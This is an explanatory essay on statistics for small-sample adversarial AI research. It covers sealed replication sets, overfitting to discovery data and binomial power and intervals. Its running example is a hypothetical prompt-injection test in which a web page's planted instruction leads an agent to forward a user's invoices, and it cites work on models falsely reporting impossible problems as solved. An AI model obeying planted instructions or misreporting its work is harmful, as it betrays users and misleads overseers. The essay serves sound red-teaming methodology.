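# Sealed replication sets in small-sample adversarial AI research

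## What is a sealed replication set, and which studies need one?

A sealed replication set is a portion of a study's recorded events that researchers set aside unread while they develop an explanation from the rest, then use once to test that explanation. The practice matters most when events are few, as they often are for researchers who attack or stress-test AI systems to find failures before others exploit them. If a system withstands nearly every attack, months of trying may yield only a few dozen confirmed failures, with no quick way to get more.

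Suppose a team is testing an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser. The testers plant hostile instructions in web pages the agent will read, such as an order to forward the user's invoices to a stranger. The agent nearly always ignores these instructions, but in 48 runs it obeys. The testers read the 48 transcripts, and after some days one of them notices that in most of the runs the agent had gone a long while without restating what its user wanted. The team proposes that the agent obeys a planted instruction when the user's task no longer appears in its recent text. This is a mechanism, meaning an explanation precise enough to score on a new event. Its marker is the number of words between the agent's last restatement of the task and the planted instruction.

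The explanation may well be right, but a patient reader could have drawn many others from the same transcripts, and checking this one against the events that suggested it provides little evidence that it's correct. Researchers can avoid this problem by dividing the rare-event set (the confirmed cases of the uncommon failure) into three parts before anyone reads it. They may use the **discovery set** however they like, including to try out mechanisms and rewrite the scoring rule. Nobody on the study inspects the **sealed replication set** until the team has fixed the mechanism and the test, and then the team scores it once. The **reserve set** stays sealed after that, for a later test whose conditions the team stated in advance.

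### Why failures need non-events beside them

Besides dividing the failures, the team needs to examine successes, because a feature present in every failure may be present in every success too. Suppose 40 of the 48 failure transcripts show a long gap since the last restatement. The team can't tell whether long gaps are related to failure until someone has looked for them in runs where the agent ignored the plant.

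Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied errors in which a language model doing multi-step mathematics writes one wrong plus or minus sign but gets the rest of the arithmetic right. Measuring the network layer by layer, they found that the push towards the wrong sign peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 70 to 100% of confirmed errors, depending on the model and the task. They also probed correct solutions at a matching sign and found that models committed to the right sign just as late, with one exception (one model on one task). Late commitment was therefore a feature of writing signs in general, though without the correct solutions it could have been mistaken for a cause of error. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) similarly reports that agents retry the same failed tool in about 47% of error events whether or not the run eventually succeeds.

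The non-events also have to be comparable, because a careless choice can reverse a result. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs of programming agents were longer on average than successful ones under every configuration, but this comparison pooled easy tasks with hard ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared successes and failures on the same task and found that the successful runs were longer. *Failure as a Process* (2026) credits this reversal to Mehtiyev and Assunção and puts the number of runs at 9,374. Hard tasks lengthen runs and also cause failures, so run length in the pooled comparison was a proxy for difficulty. Even in the same-task comparison, the successes and failures came from different agents, and more capable agents may work for longer.

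A good non-event therefore shares both the task and the agent. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) uses pairs of runs by the same agent, on the same task, with the same tools. In each pair, one run succeeded with an ordinary simulated user and the other failed with a deliberately awkward one. Annotators marked where the failed run went wrong and the corresponding point in the successful run, which also matched the runs by stage.

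The hypothetical team needs this care because a long run leaves more room for a long gap. It therefore pairs each of its 48 failures with a run in which the same agent, on the same task, ignored the same instruction planted in the same page. A matched pair is an event and a comparable non-event, both scored on the same marker.

### Forty-eight pairs and a coin

A pair counts as a hit if the gap was longer in the failure than in its partner, and the team can settle exact ties with a coin toss. The hit rate is the share of pairs that are hits. If the mechanism is irrelevant, the failure and its partner are equally likely to have the longer gap, so the expected hit rate is 50%, or 24 hits in 48 pairs. The figures below are binomial calculations for this invented example and assume that the pairs are independent.

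In the best case, someone outside the team wrote the mechanism down before the first transcript existed, so no pairs are needed to find it and all 48 can go into one test. Even then, 48 coin flips give exactly 24 heads only about 11% of the time, and between 18 and 30 heads about 94% of the time. A mechanism with 29 hits, or 60%, may look respectable, but coin flips often do as well. Small samples stray from 50% more than people expect, and Discover's *Machine Learning* reports Combrisson and Jerbi's complaint that neuroscientists often overlook this.

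The team therefore sets a pass bar in advance, which is the result that will count as replication. The general reason, given in *Statistical Significance Tests* (Cox, 1982), is that conclusions from limited data are uncertain, so it is good to measure and control the probability of drawing a wrong one. The **false-positive rate** is the probability that a worthless mechanism clears the bar by luck. A true mechanism may also miss the bar, and **power** is the probability that a true mechanism of a stated strength clears it.

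| Pass bar (hits out of 48) | False-positive rate | Power if the true hit rate is 60% | Power if the true hit rate is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.6% | 42% | 90% |
| 31 | 3.0% | 31% | 84% |
| 34 | 0.3% | 8% | 52% |

Raising the bar by one hit lowers the false-positive rate from just above the customary 5% to comfortably below it, which is a good reason to choose the bar before counting the hits. A stricter bar also reduces power. With the bar at 31 hits, a real mechanism with a true hit rate of 70% still fails about one test in six, and a weaker one with a hit rate of 60% fails more often than it passes. A failed test therefore does not by itself refute a mechanism. Geneticists had the same problem, and Liu, Papasian and colleagues (2008) warned them in *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* not to expect every true finding to replicate.

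Passing the bar doesn't show how strong the mechanism is, so the team also reports a **confidence interval**, a range of true hit rates that fit the result reasonably well. Over many repeated studies, the procedure for calculating a 95% interval produces ranges that contain the true value about 95% of the time. If the team scores 34 hits out of 48, or 71%, the interval runs from roughly 57% to 82% (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions). That range excludes the 50% expected from coin flips, but it includes both a mechanism that barely beats a coin and one that sorts four pairs in five correctly. A set of 48 pairs is too small to distinguish between them.

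In practice, the team has to read some of the 48 failures to find a mechanism. Those pairs cannot then be used in the test, so the test has less power.

### Where the idea comes from

Statisticians formalised the idea in the 1970s. In 1973 Moran proposed splitting a sample in two, using the first part to find the direction in which a quantity departs from its supposed value and the second to test for a departure in that direction. According to *Simple sufficient condition for inadmissibility of Moran's single-split test* (Jacobovic, 2021), Moran thought that much of natural science already works this way, with people looking over a large body of evidence, noticing something, and then testing whether it is real. *A note on data splitting with e-values* (Vovk, 2020) describes Cox's 1975 version, which concerns several populations of which one may have a mean above zero. The investigator picks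 the population with the largest mean in the first portion of the data and tests only that one on the second. In 2009 Heller and colleagues applied the method to matched pairs. *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies* (2026) describes how they randomly divided the pairs into a "planning sample", used to decide what to test, and an "analysis sample", used to test it.

Geneticists look for variants linked to a disease in one group of people, the discovery cohort, and check them in another, the replication cohort. The first genome-wide association study, which searched across the genome for such variants, had 96 cases and 50 controls in 2005. Huffman (2018), in *Examining the current standards for genetic discovery and replication*, calls independent replication a guiding principle of the field since then. The replication cohort can be an entirely new group of people. In *Systematic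 Evaluation of Pleiotropy Identifies 6 Further Loci*, a study of coronary artery disease, the researchers looked for variants in 42,335 patients and 78,240 controls, then checked them in a separately assembled cohort of 30,533 patients and 42,530 controls with no overlap. A team with 48 failures has no second cohort, so it must set aside some of those failures to serve as one.

The test set comes from machine learning. *Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge teaching handout, divides data into training data, development data for tuning, and test data for the final evaluation. In practice, researchers run many experiments and then test the best result for significance. The handout calls this invalid, and adds that the problem does not arise if the test set is used only once. Some researchers use it more than once, and the term "test set" does not mean the same thing to everyone. Because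 of this inconsistency in meaning, *I tried a bunch of things* (Hosseini, Powell and colleagues, 2020), a paper on the analysis of brain recordings, proposes the term "lock box" for data that nobody consults until every setting of the analysis is final, which is effectively a sealed replication set.

Names for sealed replication sets still vary. *Before the Choice* (2026) has a "LOCKED-TEST" set, which its researchers opened once, and *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) has "sealed" test sets. The terms "discovery", "sealed replication" and "reserve" are not standard anywhere, and a familiar label does not guarantee that a set was sealed. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, divides its papers into "discovery" and "confirmatory" parts, but its researchers had access to all the papers when they developed their preprocessing code. They call the division an internal replication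 device, not a genuinely held-out sample.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) uses data in something close to all three roles. Zhu and Pu tested whether a trace, the log of an agent's run, reveals which step caused a failure as well as whether one occurred. They created the failures by inserting a wrong reference into a chosen step of a simulated workflow. The discovery part had 96 traces (72 faulty, 24 clean), and the confirmation part had 216 (144 faulty). Faulty traces from the same matched group were always kept in the same part. Zhu and Pu then generated a "blind holdout" of another 216 traces and froze it before running any model on it. When they removed the record of the agent's decisions, all five language models they tested completely lost the ability to identify the faulty step, in both the confirmation traces and the holdout.

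That is a solid replication, but the holdout is not a reserve set as defined above, because Zhu and Pu used it within the same study instead of keeping it for a later question. It also came from the same generator as the other traces, so it shows that the result holds for a new sample, but not that it holds for a new kind of failure. They weren't short of events either, since they could always have generated more, and they put the cost of reproducing the whole experiment at about $2,400 in model charges.

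### Studies that can do without one

A study needs a sealed set when its mechanism came from reading the events, new events are hard to get, and the researchers want to claim that the mechanism is true. If any of these conditions is missing, the case for sealing weakens or disappears.

A study may have fixed its mechanism before the data existed. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) takes this further than most. (P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until one gives a significant result.) The researchers developed their protocol on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered it, along with the rule for which future models would count. They ran their confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards, so there was no data to seal beforehand.

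New events may be easy to generate. In *Where World Models Break* (2026), an automated search looks for inputs on which a world model (a system that predicts how an environment will change) goes wrong. The researchers freeze the shortlist of failures, then rerun those inputs with new random seeds and run neighbouring inputs as well. A claim about why failures happen needs different failures, because rerunning an input shows only that the same failure repeats. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) added new cases to its study of models that report impossible problems as solved. The researchers fixed a second collection before running any model on it, then retested their two main contrasts on the 21 pairs it added.

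Failures are more worth sealing when the system under test is more accurate, because they are harder to collect. Agarwal and colleagues needed 675 determinant problems to collect enough sign errors from one model and 4,050 problems for a more accurate one. On their calculus task, two of the five models produced only 36 and 43 errors across the discovery and held-out batches combined.

Lastly, a study may claim only to suggest hypotheses. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) has researchers declare which analyses test a hypothesis and which only generate one, and report them that way. *Readable Is Not Steerable* labels each individual result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc. The team with the 48 transcripts could read all of them, publish its idea about forgotten tasks as exploratory, and leave others to test it on different failures. This is respectable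 as long as nobody later cites the idea as a finding.

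## Why does a mechanism chosen after seeing the data need new data?

Suppose the team with the 48 matched pairs wants to claim that its idea about forgotten tasks is true. It reads 20 of the pairs as its discovery set and leaves the other 28 unread. The mechanism gets 15 hits out of 20. A mechanism with no predictive value would do at least that well only 2.1% of the time, so luck looks like a poor explanation.

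But 2.1% is right only if the team picked the mechanism before it read anything. The team picked this one because it fitted the 20 pairs better than the other ideas it considered.

### The best of twenty coins

Let p be the probability that one worthless mechanism reaches a given score by luck. It misses that score with probability 1 − p. If the team tries k worthless mechanisms and their results are independent, all of them miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one reaches the score is therefore

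1 − (1 − p)^k

For a score of 15 hits, p is 0.0207. With 20 candidates the formula gives 34%, so a team with only worthless ideas has about a one in three chance of finding a mechanism that scores at least this well. The table gives the same binomial calculation for other scores and for a longer search.

| Score on 20 discovery pairs | One worthless mechanism | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
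| 14 or more | 5.8% | 70% | 99.7% |
| 15 or more | 2.1% | 34% | 88% |
| 16 or more | 0.6% | 11% | 45% |

Real candidates are seldom independent. A gap measured in words and a gap measured in steps will usually rise and fall together, so trying both amounts to fewer than two independent attempts. This overlap lowers the 34%, though nobody can say by how much without knowing all the candidates. The probability can't exceed 20 times 2.1%, or 41%, no matter how the 20 candidates are related.

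Reading more pairs doesn't help much either. Suppose the team searches all 48 and still requires at least 31 hits. A single worthless mechanism meets that threshold 3.0% of the time, but the best of 20 independent worthless mechanisms meets it 45% of the time.

This is **discovery-set overfitting**: the team chooses a mechanism that fits accidents of the discovery events and so fails on others. New pairs solve the problem because they had no part in the choice. A worthless mechanism that scored 15 out of 20 in the discovery set goes back to being a coin on pairs that nobody has read, and its chance of 15 hits in another 20 is 2.1% again. That holds whether the team found it among 20 candidates or 20,000, so the team doesn't need to know how many it tried. (If the mechanism fails and the team tries another on the same sealed pairs, the count starts to climb again.)

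### Choices that nobody counts

A team that knew its number of candidates could correct for it by demanding a higher score. Usually it doesn't know, because most of the candidates never felt like candidates. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain why. They distinguish four ways of testing a hypothesis:

- running the only test available;
- choosing one test from several before seeing the data;
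- running one test whose details depend on the data, so that different data would have led to a different test;
- running many tests and reporting the best, which people call "fishing".

Gelman and Loken think researchers commonly run one test that they chose partly based on the data, then defend it as if they had chosen it in advance. They think researchers seldom run many tests and report only those that succeed.

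The team with the transcripts has plenty of room to do this. It could measure the gap in words, steps or minutes. It could count as a restatement only an exact repetition of the user's request, or also accept a paraphrase, or even a passing mention in the agent's plan. It could keep or drop runs in which the agent visited the page twice. It could look at all tasks, only those involving email, or only those involving payments. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 3, or 54 versions of one idea. If the versions were independent and worthless, there would be a 68% chance that at least one would reach 15 hits. They overlap heavily, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above the 2.1% for a single version. The team may have computed only one version, after noticing in the transcripts that two of the misses were odd runs with repeated visits and thinking of a good reason to leave such runs out.

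Published work contains many choices like these. Gelman and Loken discuss a study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle and compared those days with all the others. In the same year and journal, Durante and colleagues compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25, left out the remaining days, and reported opposite effects on the politics of single women and women in relationships. Each set of choices is defensible, but a difference in pink alone, or in only one age group, would also have fit Beall and Tracy's theory. In a third study, of arm circumference and attitudes to redistribution, the main result was not significant among American subjects until the researchers removed two questionnaire items. They removed them because the items were unreliable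 in the United States, which they learned from the data.

Gelman and Loken argue that researchers who ran only one analysis can still have something to correct for, because a false-positive rate describes what would have happened with other data. The team can claim the 2.1% only if it would have scored the same marker in the same way whatever the 20 transcripts contained. It can't show this, because if the failures had clustered in long web pages, it would have proposed a mechanism about long pages, with an equally good explanation. This can happen without dishonesty, and Gelman and Loken regret having used the word "fishing" because it implies some.

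They accept forming hypotheses from data, and write that their own most important ones came from looking at it. When data are easy to collect, they recommend an exploratory study, then a second one with a fixed protocol. When nobody can collect more, as with wars or financial crises, they suggest analysing all the relevant comparisons together instead of picking one. The team with 48 failures is between these two cases, since it can keep some of them unread.

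### Real mechanisms look stronger than they are

Some mechanisms that a team finds by reading are real, but their discovery scores are still too high on average, because the team is more likely to notice a mechanism when luck makes it look stronger than it is. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

To calculate the size of the effect in the example, suppose the team takes an idea seriously only if it scores at least 15 out of 20.

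| True hit rate | Probability of 15 or more hits | Average score among those that reach 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (worthless) | 2.1% | 77% |
| 60% | 13% | 78% |
| 70% | 42% | 80% |

Reaching 15 hits is evidence that a mechanism is real, because real mechanisms get there more often than worthless ones. But the score is almost useless for estimating how strong the mechanism is, because mechanisms that sort 60% and 70% of pairs correctly will both appear to sort nearly 80% once they reach 15 hits.

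Selection can also get the direction wrong. Suppose the true hit rate is only 55%, and a strong pattern in either direction would have interested the team. If failures had followed short gaps instead, the team might have argued that an agent which has just restated its task is primed to accept the next instruction as part of it. At least 15 of the 20 pairs will agree in one direction or the other about 6% of the time, and in roughly one in ten of those cases the direction will be wrong. Statisticians distinguish these errors of sign from errors of magnitude, and both become more common as samples shrink and true effects weaken.

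An inflated score also distorts plans for the next test. Gelman and Loken describe an experiment by Nosek, Spies and Motyl on perceptual judgement and political attitudes, which found a large and statistically significant relationship. Instead of publishing, the three researchers gathered a large new sample and repeated the analysis under a fixed protocol. From the strength of the first result, they estimated that the replication had over 99% power. It failed, with a p-value of .59, meaning that luck alone would produce a result at least that strong 59% of the time. The relationship either didn't exist or was much weaker than it had first seemed, so the real power was far below 99%. A team that expects 75% on its sealed pairs because it saw 75% in its discovery set is making the same calculation.

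### Circular analysis in neuroscience

A brain scan gives researchers more to choose from than a set of transcripts does. It typically covers about 100,000 small volumes, called voxels, and researchers often pick out a few for close analysis. Picking the voxels and testing them on the same data is called circular analysis, or "double dipping". *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) showed how much this can change the results by running a common type of analysis on random numbers.

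The researchers began with real brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects. In some trials the subjects judged whether the object was animate, and in others whether it was pleasant. The researchers asked whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex revealed the object's category and which judgement the person was making. They used all the scanning runs to select voxels that responded differently to at least one pair of conditions. Then they trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the category and the judgement with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

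When the researchers put random numbers through the same steps, they got equivalent accuracy. The division into odd and even runs didn't provide a proper test because they had already used the even runs to help choose the voxels. Once they selected voxels on separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, so that finding had been entirely an artefact. Accuracy for the category fell to about 75% but remained significant, so the circular analysis had exaggerated a real effect.

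If the team skims all 48 pairs to choose a marker and then "tests" the marker on 28 of them, it repeats the error, however carefully it separates the 28 afterwards.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also give a geometric reason why flexible explanations are easy to fit. A straight line can always separate two points on a plane, and a flat boundary in a space of 100 dimensions can always separate 100 points into any two groups, even if the points are pure noise. If a team scores each transcript on enough features and can weight them freely, it can always find a combination that separates its failures from its successes.

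The problem remains even when the selection step uses strict statistics. In a simulation, the researchers made a brain region equally active in two conditions, A and B, and inactive in a third, D. They located the region by looking for voxels more active in A than in D, with a rigorous correction for the number of voxels searched. Then they compared A with B on the same data. The true difference was zero, but the test showed a significant difference in 20 of 100 simulations, when about 5 would be expected by chance. The correction had kept them from finding a region where none existed, but some voxels at the edge of the real region were still selected because noise had raised their readings in A.

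Kriegeskorte and colleagues then examined all 134 functional brain-scan studies that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little information to judge. They didn't conclude that the 57 papers were wrong. A paper's main claim may not depend on its circular analysis, and the distortion may be small. But readers can't tell which circular analyses were harmless without a new analysis.

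### Eighteen cases become twenty-nine

An early result in *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (Kim, 2026) later disappeared. Kim trained a language model to write legal arguments while a frozen copy of the same model attacked them, and rewarded the model when its argument survived. Kim compared this with an otherwise identical training run that had no opponent and no reward for survival. One test measured how much of its score each model retained on the same cases after an attack.

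The model trained with an opponent was ahead by about 29% on 18 cases. When Kim enlarged the set to 29 cases, it was slightly behind, with an average retained score of 0.051 against the other model's 0.058. The whole deficit came from one case, on which the models differed by about 0.2. They tied on the other 28. Kim calls the early advantage a small-sample artefact and warns that small adversarial sets can produce large, plausible effects.

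The warning is sound, but the reversal is odd evidence for it. If 28 of the 29 cases were ties and the remaining one favoured the model trained without an opponent, then the other model cannot have led on any subset of 18. Either the original 18 cases had different scores the first time, or some of them were not in the enlarged set. Kim doesn't explain the discrepancy. The scoring, the models or the attacks may have changed between the two measurements, in which case the number of cases isn't the only reason the advantage vanished.

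The score had a separate fault. It counted how many of the legal authorities in a reference answer the model had cited, and it was supposed to fall when the opponent's rebuttal cited the same ones. Kim found that a strong opponent cites the law on its own side instead, so the rebuttal had almost no effect and the score measured only how well the model matched the reference answer. New cases, sealed or not, would not have fixed this, because a faulty measure can be wrong in the same way on every sample. Kim replaced the score with comparisons by a separate model that didn't know which system wrote each argument. The model trained with an opponent won 28 comparisons, lost 29 and tied 9.

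The enlarged set was not a sealed test either, because it still included the cases that had suggested the result, along with any luck in them. Suppose the team's mechanism is worthless and the team adds 10 fresh pairs to the 20 that gave it 15 hits. The team should expect 5 more hits, for a total of 20 out of 30. A fair coin does at least that well only 4.9% of the time, so the mechanism would still seem to pass at the customary 5% level. On the 10 fresh pairs alone, its expected score would be 50%. Kim's advantage vanished even with the original cases included, but if it had survived, the 29 cases would have been weak confirmation.

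### Does it matter when someone thought of the hypothesis?

All this assumes that the history of a hypothesis affects how far the evidence supports it, which philosophers have argued about since the nineteenth century. A hypothesis *predicts* an observation if nobody used the observation to construct it, and *accommodates* it if somebody did. Predictivists hold that prediction supports a hypothesis more strongly than accommodation does. John Maynard Keynes disagreed in 1921. If a hypothesis is just a guess, he wrote, the lucky fact that it came before the evidence "adds nothing whatever to its value" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, 2018). He thought that prediction seems special because people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason and the data together support the hypothesis.

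A mechanism with a true hit rate of 70% is about 12 times as likely as a coin to get the example's score of exactly 15 out of 20. On Keynes's view, that factor is the same whether the idea came before or after seeing the data. But suppose that only one in a hundred of the ideas people get from reading transcripts is a real mechanism of that strength, and the rest predict no better than a coin. The odds start at 1 to 99, and 15 hits raise them to 12 to 99, a probability of 11%. For someone with independent grounds for giving the mechanism a 50% chance, the same 15 hits would raise the odds from even to 12 to 1, or 92%.

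Keynes is right that a hypothesis isn't defective just because it was built from data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Colin Howson, a philosopher who takes Keynes's side. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and concludes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. The data that produced this hypothesis also support it well. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, separates good cases from bad ones by asking how probable it was that the hypothesis would pass if it were false. That probability is practically zero for an average calculated from a class's test scores, but high for a correlation picked out of many, as in a study that compared numerous features of infant care with numerous later traits. The team's discovery result resembles the correlation, since the best of 20 worthless mechanisms gets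 15 hits a third of the time.

Keynes's view is hard to apply because nobody knows the starting odds. The "one in a hundred" above is invented, and the team is badly placed to supply a better figure because it has already seen the transcripts, and the mechanism now seems like common sense. Peter Lipton, another philosopher in the debate, argued that scientists who have adjusted a hypothesis to fit the data may find it more natural than their colleagues do.

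In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) defend a limited predictivism. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their argument, Penny Predictor forms a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before she proposes hers. How they reached their theories makes no further difference if the theories are the same, or if a critic can measure each theory's tendency to overfit. One such measure is Akaike's criterion, the logarithm of the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the theory, minus the number of adjustable parameters. But if the critic can't inspect the theories or the methods behind them, Penny's success is a reason to think that she didn't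 overfit.

Two hypothetical researchers, Penny and Annie, each have the same 48 pairs. Annie reads all of them, proposes the mechanism about forgotten tasks, and counts 34 hits. Penny reads 20 and leaves the other 28 sealed. She proposes the same mechanism with 15 hits, then scores the sealed pairs and finds 19 more, for the same total of 34. Keynes would say that the two have the same evidence, and Hitchcock and Sober would agree, because the mechanism is the same. But an outsider who wants to know whether luck could explain Annie's result needs to know how many mechanisms she tried. A single worthless mechanism would get 34 or more hits out of 48 only 0.3% of the time, but the best of 20 independent ones would do so 5% of the time, and the best of 100 would do so 24% of the time. For Penny's 28 sealed pairs, the chance of getting 19 or more hits by luck is 4.4%, however many ideas she discarded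 before unsealing them.

If we count only Penny's sealed pairs, Annie has the better case as long as she considered at most 16 independent candidates. Beyond that, Penny has the better case. Annie probably can't tell whether she considered more than 16, because many of her candidates were choices she didn't notice making. Hitchcock and Sober's view therefore suits the team better than Keynes's, but only because a mechanism written in prose after days of reading has no parameters that anyone can count.

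It also explains why falsely claiming to have predicted a result is serious. *State of the field*, a review of the debate, quotes Gardner's judgement that lying about this would be akin to fabricating results. If Annie falsely said that she had kept 28 pairs unread, her hits would be the same, but outsiders would think the probability of getting them by luck was 4.4% when it might be several times higher.

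## How many events does a reliable claim need?

Penny's 28 sealed pairs were enough to make luck an unlikely explanation of her result, but the number a team needs depends on what it claims. The team with the 48 transcripts might claim only that its mechanism does better than chance. It might claim that the mechanism is strong, for instance that it sorts more than 70% of pairs correctly. Or it might change the agent to restate the task more often, and then claim that the agent obeys fewer than one planted instruction in a hundred.

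If the true hit rate is 80%, a test on 20 pairs will usually show that the mechanism does better than chance. Showing that it sorts more than 70% of pairs correctly takes about 150 pairs. Supporting the claim about the repaired agent takes 299 attacks without a failure. These figures, and the others calculated for the example below, come from binomial calculations that assume independent events unless the text says otherwise.

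### Beating a coin

If a mechanism is worthless, each pair is a coin toss, and n pairs can come out in 2^n equally likely ways. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose which k of the n pairs are hits. The probability that a worthless mechanism scores at least c hits is then

[C(n, c) + C(n, c + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2^n

In an exact binomial test, the team calculates the probability of meeting its pass bar by chance and checks that this probability doesn't exceed the false-positive rate it is willing to accept. The test is exact because it adds up the binomial probabilities instead of approximating them with a bell curve, which matters when n is small.

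Four hits out of four happen by luck one time in 16, or 6.25%, so no result on four pairs can meet the customary 5% threshold. Five out of five happen by luck one time in 32, or 3.1%, so the claim needs at least five pairs. With only five, a result with even one miss fails to meet the threshold, because at least four hits happen by luck 19% of the time. Even a mechanism with a true hit rate of 90% gets all five only 59% of the time.

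A stricter ceiling of 2.5% is also common. It matches the usual two-sided 5% test, which allots 2.5% to each direction, since the team predicted only one direction. To find out how many pairs it needs, the team picks a hit rate it wants to be able to detect. For each number of pairs, n, it finds the lowest bar that keeps the false-positive rate at or below 2.5%, then calculates the power at that hit rate. The table gives the smallest n with at least 80% power.

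| True hit rate | Pairs needed | Pass bar | False-positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 10 | 1.9% | 89% |
| 80% | 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 80% |
| 70% | 49 | 32 | 2.2% | 81% |
| 60% | 199 | 114 | 2.4% | 80% |

Weak mechanisms are expensive. The random spread of a hit rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so a mechanism half as far from 50% needs about four times as many. For a true hit rate h, a bell-curve approximation gives

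n ≈ [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(h(1 − h))) / (h − 0.5)]²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 2.5% false-positive rate and 0.84 to 80% power. The formula gives 47 pairs for a hit rate of 70% and 194 pairs for 60%, but both counts are slightly too low.

In a small sample, adding a pair can lower the test's power. With 49 pairs, the bar is 32 hits and the power against a 70% mechanism is 81%. With 50 pairs, a bar of 32 would let through too many worthless mechanisms, so the bar rises to 33 and the power falls to 78%. A team should therefore calculate the bar and the power for the exact number of pairs it has sealed.

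With 28 sealed pairs and a 2.5% ceiling on false positives, a claim needs at least 20 hits. A mechanism with a true hit rate of 80% would reach 20 hits 91% of the time, but one with a hit rate of 70% would do so only 53% of the time. Penny's 19 hits would fall one short, though they would be enough under a 5% ceiling.

### Showing how strong the mechanism is

Suppose a team seals 20 pairs, sets the bar at 15, and scores exactly 15. The mechanism has beaten a coin. To find out which hit rates are compatible with the score, the team can use a confidence interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The lower limit L is the hit rate at which a score of 15 *or more* would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit U is the hit rate at which a score of 15 *or fewer* would happen only 2.5% of the time. For x hits in n pairs, L and U solve

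Σ (k from x to n) C(n, k) L^k (1 − L)^(n − k) = 0.025

Σ (k from 0 to x) C(n, k) U^k (1 − U)^(n − k) = 0.025

For 15 hits out of 20, the interval runs from 51% to 91%, which is a very loose estimate of the effect's strength. The lower limit exceeds 50% if and only if the result passes the exact test at 2.5%, so readers can also tell from the interval whether the result passes.

Even with 20 hits out of 20, the lower limit is only 83%, because the equation for it reduces to L^20 = 0.025. A team that wants to claim a hit rate above 90% needs at least 36 pairs with no misses.

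To claim that the hit rate exceeds 70%, the team needs a confidence interval entirely above 70%. With 20 pairs, this requires at least 19 hits, because 18 hits give a lower limit of 68%. A mechanism with a true hit rate of 80% will produce 19 or 20 hits only 7% of the time. The team would need roughly 150 pairs for an 80% chance of supporting this claim, more than seven times as many as it needs to show that the same mechanism performs better than chance.

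The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, and often more. Hits come in whole numbers, so no rule can achieve exactly 95% for every true hit rate. Clopper and Pearson accepted a wider interval so that the rate would never fall below 95%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared it with the alternatives by simulating small tests of language models. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, then generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. That made 80,000 sets, and they repeated the whole exercise five times. Because they knew the true accuracies, they could count how often each kind of interval contained them.

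The usual interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed score, did badly. It relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. If a model answers everything correctly, the estimated standard error is zero, so 20 correct answers out of 20 give an interval containing only 100%. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results to see how much they vary, also did poorly. Wilson's interval did well, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these over the Clopper–Pearson interval, which they consider too wide in practice.

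The simulation favours the Bayesian interval because it draws the true accuracies from the uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues checked whether this mattered by drawing mostly high or mostly low accuracies while leaving the method unchanged. The Bayesian interval generally still did at least as well as the usual one.

Wilson's interval suits a team that wants to estimate a hit rate. For a pass-or-fail test, Clopper–Pearson's guaranteed coverage makes it preferable despite its wider interval, because the two methods can disagree near the pass threshold. If all 48 pairs went into one test and 31 were hits, Wilson's interval would start at 50.4% and exclude the 50% rate expected from coin flips. But coin flips would produce 31 or more hits 3.0% of the time, so the result fails the exact test at 2.5%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval includes 50%.

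### Showing that a failure is rare

The 48 pairs cannot show how often the agent fails, because the team chose them for containing a failure. Estimating the failure rate requires data from every attempt, including those in which the agent did not fail.

Suppose the team repairs the agent and runs n new attacks, and the agent resists them all. If its true failure rate is q, this happens with probability (1 − q)^n. The team can rule out any q that makes this probability less than 5%, so the upper limit is the solution of

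(1 − q)^n = 0.05, which is q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small q the logarithm of 1 − q is about −q. The upper limit is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If none of 300 attacks succeeds, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 attacks with no successes. To rule out a rate of 1%, the team needs 299 attacks if none succeeds, but 473 if one does. These limits apply only to attacks of the kind the team ran.

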